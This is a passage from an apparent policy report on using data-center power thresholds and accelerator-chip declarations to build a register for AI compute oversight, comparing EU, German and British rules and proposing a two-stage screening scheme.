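Suppose a company builds a hall that can power 1.2 MW of servers, and its first tenants install 0.4 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, the hall needs a connection of about 1.6 MW to run at full capacity.

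| Rule | Limit | What counts | This site | Must it register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | 0.5 MW | IT equipment installed so far | 0.4 MW | No |
| German register | 0.3 MW | Connection capacity, without duplicate feeds | 1.6 MW | Yes |
| British bill, design reading | 1 MW | Power the site can supply to IT equipment | 1.2 MW | Yes |

The EU's approach most accurately describes what the site has today, but it is the least useful as a warning. Its reports also cover the previous year, with the first, for 2023, due in September 2024 and later ones due each May. A site that installed its first servers in January 2026 would not have to report until May 2027. In those 16 months, it could complete several frontier-scale training runs.

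### Who reported in the first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY wrote with two research institutes, counted reports from 770 data centers. It estimated that the EU had 2,199, which gives a response rate of 35%.

Nobody knows how many of the 2,199 sites were large enough to have a duty to report, so that percentage isn't a compliance rate. Of the 770 that did report, 608 were above 500 kW. The response rate among sites with a duty to report was 28% if every site in the estimate was above the limit, and 55% if only half were. The estimate relies partly on an online directory that operators join voluntarily, so the true total could be higher.

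Results varied widely between countries. The table shows the seven countries with the most data centers. The last column counts only sites that disclosed their power.

| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share | Reports from sites above 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
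| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |

Six countries supplied no data that the consultants could use. Germany supplied 44% of the reports, probably partly because it has a national register, though some of its data arrived late.

The last column matters most for AI oversight. Only 55 reports in the EU came from sites above 10 MW, the size at which outsiders can reliably detect a site by satellite. Ireland and the Netherlands both host large cloud campuses, yet together they account for five of the 55. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data, and 31 of the 85 Dutch reports gave no installed power.

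Some reports are missing because the scheme was new, operators had trouble with bulk uploads, and some operators were still sending in their 2023 data in June 2025. Three-quarters of the 71 people who rated the scheme at a workshop found it difficult or fairly difficult, but these problems should ease as operators gain practice.

No country could supply a full list of the data centers on its territory, so the EU had no independent list to check its register against. The Commission's staff sent reminders and asked trade associations to pass them on, but they couldn't write to operators they didn't know about.

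Participation doesn't seem to have improved much since the first assessment. The Commission publishes totals on an online dashboard, which in April 2026 covered 776 data centers, six more than the first assessment, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. These data centers had 6.4 gigawatts (GW) of installed IT power and a weighted average PUE of 1.36.

The EU database may cover a larger share of power capacity than of sites. DCNN's *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report* gives an industry estimate of 14.8 GW of IT power in Europe in 2025, and the database's 6.4 GW would be 43% of that. The estimate includes London and other places outside the EU, so the database could cover around half of the EU's own capacity. Even then, it would be missing several gigawatts.

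### Errors in the figure that decides who must report

The first assessment put the average installed IT power at 17 MW per site and the median at 1.3 MW. That average is too high to believe, even though a few huge campuses will always pull it above the median. At 17 MW each, the approximately 720 sites that gave a usable figure would have had more than 12 GW in total, while the industry estimate for all of Europe in 2023, the year the data describe, was only 10.5 GW.

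The gap between 12 GW and the 6.4 GW that the dashboard later showed most likely comes from a handful of entries in the wrong unit. An operator that entered a 1 MW site's power in watts instead of kilowatts would have registered a 1,000 MW site, and six such mistakes would be enough to explain the gap. The consultants list misread units among the probable sources of error.

Not all of their checks were strict enough to find such mistakes. In one, a site passed if its installed power in kilowatts was no larger than its annual energy use in kilowatt-hours, and 97% of entries passed. A site would pass this check if it ran at full power for just one hour a year.

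A better check is to divide the year's energy use by the installed power, which gives the number of hours the site would have had to run at full power. A year has 8,760 hours, so any higher result means at least one figure is wrong. Only 69% of the entries gave a plausible number of hours. Many of the 183 that failed gave results below 50 hours or above 8,760.

The assessment rates 77% of sites as reliable overall, which is hard to reconcile with a 31% failure rate on one of its own tests. The failure rate is more relevant to a power trigger, because installed power determines whether a site has to report.

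Strange numbers are sometimes correct. A data center that opened late in the year may have run its cooling and charged its batteries with hardly any servers in place, which produces a very high PUE and very few full-power hours. An official can't tell these numbers from a typing error without asking.

The Commission's software accepted all of these entries because it had no automatic validation. The consultants recommended showing warnings while the operator fills in the form. These warnings are easy to add and would catch the thousandfold errors, but they would not catch an operator who entered 450 kW instead of 550 kW.

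### Landlords and their tenants' servers

Of the data centers that reported, 54% offer colocation. A colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, while its customers install and manage their own servers. The EU rules distinguish this from co-hosting, in which customers use the operator's servers.

A landlord can measure the electricity that goes to each tenant's racks, and normally bills for it. This is probably why 96% of sites gave a usable figure for IT energy and 94% for installed IT power. But the landlord may not know what the servers in those racks are rated to draw, so the "installed" power a colocation site reports may be the amount its tenants have reserved or the peak it has metered.

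The bigger difficulty is reporting what the servers can do. The EU regulation requires colocation operators to collect their tenants' figures for server capacity, storage and data traffic, and to report the totals. Contracts often treat this information as the tenant's property and forbid the operator to share it without consent. The operator of a site with dozens of tenants must also get figures from all of them in the same format. Uptime Institute (2025) told the Commission that the requirement "has proved to be unworkable".

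This is a serious problem for using a data center register for AI, because server capacity is the item on the EU form closest to computing speed. AI developers rent much of their computing, so some of the most relevant clusters may belong to tenants whose landlords know only how much power the clusters draw.

The capacity measure suits ordinary servers better than AI servers, so full cooperation from tenants wouldn't have solved the problem. Operators use different metrics for servers built around standard processors and those built around graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100, and a total that mixes the two can't be converted into FLOP/s. Uptime Institute wanted operators to report the two types separately and name the metric they used for each. The Commission's consultants conceded that the measure may have been too vague and unable to capture GPU performance.

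Operators asked the Commission to drop the questions about customers' equipment, or at least to set different requirements for different types of data center. The consultants agreed with the second idea and suggested that the Commission reconsider the questions about data traffic, which it doesn't need for PUE or its other main efficiency measures. That makes sense for an energy database, but an AI register would need to keep the questions about equipment. It would also need to address them to the company that controls the servers, because a tenant with 5 MW of GPUs can count them far more easily than its landlord can.

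The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objected that the EU reports don't yet provide a robust baseline for rating data centers. The errors in the first round lend this objection some support. The Commission still published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on September 21, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the regulation before it could take effect. The scheme covers sites above 500 kW of IT capacity, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

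The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Operators have so far sent their figures to a database with few checks, but labels and standards would give those figures commercial consequences. Customers and competitors would then have more reason to challenge errors, but operators would also have more reason to distort their figures.

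### What Ofcom would learn

The British bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, the data center rules will start only when ministers make secondary legislation, so operators do not yet have to notify Ofcom, the regulator.

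Once the rules apply, an operator above the threshold will have three months from its designation to send Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives. It will also have to report significant changes. Ministers can add categories of information later, but the initial list doesn't cover chips, tenants or the purpose of the site.

Under the bill, Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff and enter premises, and it could fine an operator for each day that a breach continued. The EU began with a long questionnaire and little means of checking the answers, while Britain plans a short one that Ofcom could check through inspections. The British design seems better for a register, because an authority can add questions once it knows whom to ask. But the bill is meant to protect services from cyberattacks and failures, and Ofcom couldn't use these powers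 just to learn about an AI model.

The higher threshold for sites that serve only their owner also reflects that purpose. The factsheet defines these sites, called enterprise data centers, as operated "solely for the IT needs of the person who owns the data centre". A failure at a bank's private data center mainly harms the bank, while a failure at a colocation site can stop hundreds of businesses at once.

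This puts the looser limit in the wrong place for AI oversight. A developer that trained models in its own building could argue that the site served only its own needs, and would then have to register only at 10 MW, enough for about 5,000 GB300s or about 12,500 H100-equivalents. A colocation company renting space for local firms' email servers would have to register at 1 MW. The developer's argument would be weaker if the site also ran models for paying customers, but the definition doesn't make clear when a site stops serving only its owner's needs.

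Enforcement should be easier in Britain than in the EU because the British industry is concentrated. According to the factsheet, ten operators control two-thirds of live capacity. A House of Commons Library briefing by Clark (2026) puts the national total at about 2 GW, so these ten could control roughly 1.3 GW. The remaining 0.7 GW could include at most about 700 sites of 1 MW or more, and probably includes far fewer.

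British capacity is about to change quickly, though. Clark reports that the government expects the country to need around 6 GW by 2030 and has chosen five "AI Growth Zones" that can support data centers of over 500 MW. Under a voluntary scheme announced in October 2026, developers of "exceptionally strategic" sites could run on gas turbines or other on-site generation while waiting for a grid connection. A register based on IT load would include such a site from the start, whereas one based on grid contracts would omit it for its first years.

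Ministers would be able to adjust the scope as technology changes, and Ofcom may need them to as a megawatt supports more computing. They could reasonably widen or narrow the scope of a cybersecurity rule, since more efficient chips don't necessarily make more people dependent on a given data center.

Some sites would stay outside the British register at any size. The bill exempts services that the intelligence agencies provide and services that handle secret or top secret material for the government. An AI authority would need a separate arrangement for any military or intelligence computing.

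### What outsiders can still check

IT power is a better guide to computing than connection capacity is, but outsiders can only estimate it from a utility's meter or satellite images. A trigger based on IT power is therefore harder to verify from outside, which removes part of the reason for using megawatts.

The low European limits make unregistered sites harder to find. A site with 500 kW of IT equipment and a PUE of 1.4 draws 700 kW, which doesn't stand out among a utility's commercial customers. No published satellite method would find the small sites missing from the EU database.

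The public can check even less than the authorities can. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures and withholds any breakdown covering fewer than three data centers. After the Commission cited commercial confidentiality, Papaevangelou narrowed a request for site data to anonymized records. Such records would help researchers find implausible values, but nobody could match them to a building. In Memphis, by contrast, outsiders could compare xAI's permits with pictures of its turbines.

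An authority with access to the individual reports has better options. The European Commission's annexes to the EU rules require operators to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An inspector could use that record to find and read the meters between the cooling system and the servers.

Utility data can also limit how far operators understate their IT power. The Commission's consultants treat a PUE above 2.5 as suspicious. At that ratio, a data center with an IT load just under the EU's 500 kW limit would draw just under 1.25 MW in total. An authority could therefore presume that any data center drawing more than 1.25 MW has to report, and leave it to the operator to show otherwise. For Britain's 1 MW limit, the same presumption would apply above 2.5 MW.

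Some new sites would rebut the presumption truthfully because they were still half-empty, and the presumption would not catch sites between 0.5 and 1.25 MW that understated their load. It would also work only where the authority could get customer lists from utilities and identify the data centers on them. But uncertainty about PUE would hardly affect the large sites that matter most to AI oversight, since a 20 MW data center would need a PUE above 40 to fall below the EU limit of 0.5 MW.

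## Using power as a first screen before counting chips

An authority can use power capacity in megawatts to choose which sites to ask about AI, but only the operator or an inspector can answer. One option is a two-stage rule, in which the authority selects operators to question based on power capacity, then requires registration based on how many accelerator chips they have. The case for this rule depends on how power capacity compares with the other triggers an AI register could use, a chip count or a limit in FLOP/s.

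### Megawatts, accelerators or FLOP/s

| | Megawatts | Number of accelerators | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The utility and, roughly, anyone with satellite images | Inspectors inside the building, or officials with chip sales records | The same people, once they agree on a number format |
| How early | When the operator signs for power, often years before opening | When the operator orders chips, usually months before opening | When the operator orders chips |
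| How closely it tracks AI capability | Loosely, because the total includes cooling and non-AI computing | Better, but an old chip counts as much as a new one | Best of the three, though it ignores memory and algorithms |
| How fast it ages | Computing per megawatt grows by roughly 40% a year | Computing per chip has grown by about 36% a year | It keeps its meaning as chips improve, but not as algorithms do |
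| Cost to report | Almost nothing, since the figure is on the contract | An inventory, which most operators already keep | An inventory, a calculation and a definition of a cluster |

A plain count of accelerators goes out of date quickly. Between the H100 and the GB300, computing per chip rose by about 36% a year, compared with 18% a year for computing per watt in 8-bit format. The computing allowed under a fixed limit on chips would therefore have grown about twice as fast as under a fixed limit in megawatts. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids the problem, but it turns the count into a measure of computing speed.

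Operators can also run more chips on the same power by limiting how much each one draws. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that lowering each chip's power limit to 900 watts reduced its power use by 25% and its performance by 12%. With the same total power for chips, an operator could therefore run a third more of them and get up to 17% more computing. The site's power capacity would stay the same, and its chip count would overstate the increase in computing.

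The same setting could keep a site off a register. If chips account for 40% of a site's load, cutting their power by a quarter lowers the total by about 10%. That would bring a 55 MW site just under a 50 MW limit while reducing its computing by 12%.

FLOP/s comes closest to what an AI authority wants to know, but the figure depends on conventions. A 200 MW campus full of GB300s, with a PUE of 1.3, runs at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a current 120 kW rack at 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, without specifying which of the two formats applies. At that rate, the campus would reach about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

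The United States came close to using a FLOP/s trigger. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out President Biden's order. Companies would have had to notify the department each quarter if they had acquired, or planned to acquire within six months, a cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 300 gigabits per second. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its limits for clusters and models, and estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, but much of the time would have been spent answering questions about models and their security.

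President Trump revoked the order four months later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as evidence that governments can administer reporting based on computing, but adds that no one has yet tested how accurate such reports are when companies want to mislead.

### The case against facility size

Advocates of computing thresholds generally concede that computing is a proxy. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their proposal would limit the size of unmonitored clusters because a small cluster is too slow to complete a large training run in a useful time. By their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the proposal's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

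Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Power thresholds are even more likely to miss such models, because power is a proxy for computing, which is itself a proxy for capability. They are less likely to burden open-source projects, since few of these run a 50 MW data center.

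Scher and Thiergart make the most direct case against regulating by facility size, in an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They argue that a government could hide clusters of 5,000 chips and link them for training, so the sites of concern may be small. They also point out that inspectors who visit a data center will look for AI chips anyway, so it may be simpler to track the chips from the start. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, so a regulator would have few places to watch.

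In their appendix, Scher and Thiergart also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI uses. That objection has weakened as AI's share has grown. More importantly, they are writing about treaties between rivals, and they accept that a focus on data centers "may be sufficient" in less adversarial situations, such as domestic regulation.

### How a two-stage rule would work

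Scher and Thiergart also suggest narrowing the list of sites to monitor by excluding those with few AI chips, based on operators' reports confirmed by inspection. Commerce's proposal also had two steps, a short notification followed by detailed questions. A domestic rule could combine these ideas with a power screen. The limits of 50 MW and 1,000 H100-equivalents below are illustrative.

1. **Notify.** An operator notifies the authority when its site's contracted capacity or peak draw reaches 50 MW, counting power from every source. A site with no grid connection uses its planned load.
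2. **Declare.** Before the site opens, the operator lists the model and number of its accelerators, who controls them, and whether they mainly train AI models, run finished ones or do something else. An operator with no accelerators enters zero.
3. **Convert.** The authority calculates the total in H100-equivalents from published specifications, so every site gets the same number format.
4. **Release.** The authority releases any site below 1,000 H100-equivalents. The operator confirms its figures once a year and must report before it installs enough chips to cross the line.
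5. **Register.** Every other operator registers fully and keeps its entry current.
6. **Check.** Inspectors visit a sample of sites, including some that the authority has released.

The notification would give the authority a name and address early, and the operator would file the declaration once it knew what it was installing. Commerce's proposal offers a workable timetable for questions, with 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days for any clarification.

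The full register could record the same information as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which covers the location, type, quantity and network connections of the chips in each cluster, along with serial numbers where available. The treaty would require updates at least every 90 days. Less frequent updates might be enough for a domestic register if operators had to report large changes promptly.

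The form also needs a definition of an accelerator. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centers. The government has already had to revise those criteria once. Scher and colleagues instead count any chips that an operator could configure to train or run AI. This definition is harder to evade but gives operators more equipment to assess.

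The authority should record a site's declared use on the register but shouldn't base its decision to release the site on it. Declared use is harder to check than a chip count, and an operator can change it overnight.

### Four test sites

The four sites in this table are invented. Both AI sites contain only GB300s, at 2.0 kW each, and have a PUE of 1.3.

| Site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | After the power screen | After the chip declaration |
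|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW cryptocurrency mine | None | 0 | Must declare | Released |
| 80 MW ordinary cloud site | 400 H100s | 400 | Must declare | Released |
| 5 MW site full of new accelerators | 1,900 GB300s | 4,800 | No duty | Never asked |
| 200 MW AI campus | 77,000 GB300s | 192,000 | Must declare | Registers fully |

The mine's claim to run no AI chips is fairly easy to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a verifier can confirm the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty. An official could then compare the mine's output with its electricity use. If the mine drew 100 MW but produced only what 60 MW of mining machines should produce, its operator would have to explain the other 40 MW.

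The cloud site is harder to check. Its 400 H100s need only about half a megawatt, too little to show up in the site's power data. If its PUE could be between 1.2 and 1.4, its IT load could be between 57 and 67 MW. The difference is enough to power about 4,800 undeclared GB300s, or 12,000 H100-equivalents. The authority would therefore need purchase records or a visit to check the declaration. A cloud site can also exceed the registration threshold without hiding anything. If the operator devoted 5% of a 64 MW IT load to GB300s, the site would have 4,000 H100-equivalents and have to register.

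The power screen alone flags three sites, but only the campus belongs on the register. It also misses the 5 MW site, which should be registered. The chip declaration removes the mine and the cloud site, but it can't add the 5 MW site because nobody asked that site for a declaration. In general, if the power screen finds 70% of the sites with significant AI computing, the register will miss the other 30% even if every declaration is perfect.

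The 5 MW site is a serious omission. Using 8-bit numbers and running its chips at half their maximum speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in about 24 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. Lowering the power limit to 5 MW would cover the site, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds or thousands of data centers are larger than that, and most of those had no AI chips at the time of the estimate.

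### Reaching sites below the power limit

Scher and colleagues use their own judgment, rather than test results, to rate how useful various methods would be to domestic authorities looking for clusters of different sizes.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Chip sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
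| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The simplest remedy is to require a declaration from anyone with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents at a site, whatever the site's power capacity. Organizations with that many chips could afford to comply. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million.

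With that duty in place, the power screen would still help catch omissions. If a 200 MW campus on the utility's customer list had filed nothing, its owner would have to explain why. It would also be easier to penalize a mine's owner for adding accelerators without reporting them if the mine had previously declared that it had none.

For a 5 MW site, the authority would depend on sales records instead. The site's 1,900 GB300s would fill about 27 racks, and a sale of that size should appear in the accounts of the chipmaker or the server company. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from both. However, a buyer may resell chips or spread them among several buildings, so the authority would learn which company to question but not necessarily which site holds the chips. Scher and colleagues also propose requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. That is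 a heavy demand for a domestic register, so the authority could require notice only of large transfers.

Operators could also divide their chips among sites to stay below 1,000 H100-equivalents at each. Ten sites with 900 apiece would together have nearly twice as much computing as the 5 MW site. The authority could require companies to declare their national total as well as the total at each site, but it would need the sales records to check both.

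### Power as one layer of verification

Researchers who study treaty verification rarely rely on power alone. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring as one of ten methods to be combined so that one covers the gaps in another. They think an authority could reasonably estimate a site's computing from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. A state could also mask a data center's energy use or put the data center inside a power plant.

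Baker and colleagues describe a more precise use of power measurements, mostly inside the data center. One of their six largely independent layers of verification uses sensors such as power meters near the chips. The readings help a verifier estimate how much computing the chips performed and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. Their scheme uses satellite images and attempts to identify AI work from broad power readings only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. Metering near the chips goes well beyond what a register needs, but an authority could reserve it for the largest sites if it ever had to verify what they were training.

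Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into controlling known sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands and finding hidden sites. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrank, the search for hidden sites would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors at a known site can check its chips one by one however few there are, and chip tracking can begin at a handful of factories.

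This suggests that the power screen in a two-stage rule will stop being effective before the chip declaration does. An authority that expects to lower its limits should therefore start collecting sales records early, while it can still find most of the relevant sites with the power screen. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that if every new chip enters a monitored site, the search for hidden chips is needed only once, when the agreement begins. Starting the register late would leave more existing chips to trace.

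### Keeping the megawatt limit current

As chips become more efficient, a fixed limit of 50 MW lets more computing go unregistered. Legislators could lower the limit on a schedule, tie it to a measure of chip efficiency, or have an agency review it.

A schedule of limits set in law gives operators the most certainty, because they can look up the limit for their opening year before they buy land. If computing per watt grows by 40% a year, a limit that starts at 50 MW should fall to 36 MW after one year and 9 MW after five, just below the size at which satellite detection becomes doubtful. But the forecast could be wrong. The right limit after five years would be about 16 MW at the slower growth rate analysts have estimated, and about 5 MW at the faster one.

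An **efficiency link** would adjust the limit automatically as chips become more efficient. The law could set the limit at 50 MW multiplied by the starting efficiency and divided by the current efficiency, using an index from a named agency. The result would depend heavily on the choice of index. Over the three years between the H100 and the GB300, the limit would have fallen to about 30 MW if the index used 8-bit numbers for both chips, or to about 10 MW if it used 4-bit numbers for the GB300. The agency would also have to choose between the best new chip and the average chip in use, and decide what power limit to assume for each.

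Companies would have good reason to challenge those choices in court. Publishing the index a year ahead and capping each annual change would help them plan, but the cap would also make the limit slower to adjust to a sudden advance.

A **periodic review** can account for things that no formula covers, such as better algorithms and new ways to link distant sites. But operators can't know what the agency will decide, and it may decide nothing. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10^25 FLOP threshold but includes no formula for updating it automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the threshold is static while frontier training runs keep growing.

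Scher and colleagues try to make review faster. The head of their proposed technical body could change some limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The body would also test newly trained models to see whether the limits still made sense. A full review conference would meet every three years, though they say it may need to meet more often. If computing per megawatt grew 40% a year, it would rise 2.7-fold between conferences.

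Some uncertainty is acceptable in a register, because an operator covered by a lower limit would only have to file a declaration. A year's grace for existing sites would probably be enough. The burden on operators would grow if legislators later attached inspections, security standards or fees to the same limit, so they should give any new duty its own threshold.

A published schedule, reviewed every year or two, is probably the best arrangement. The review could change later steps but not the limit for the next two years, so operators planning a site would have time to adjust. The schedule should stop at about 10 MW, because a lower limit would add many sites that outsiders can't readily find.

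The exact schedule for lowering the megawatt limit would matter less because of the separate duty to declare 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with that many chips would have to declare even if the limit fell too slowly. The agency would also have to review the chip threshold as algorithms improved.
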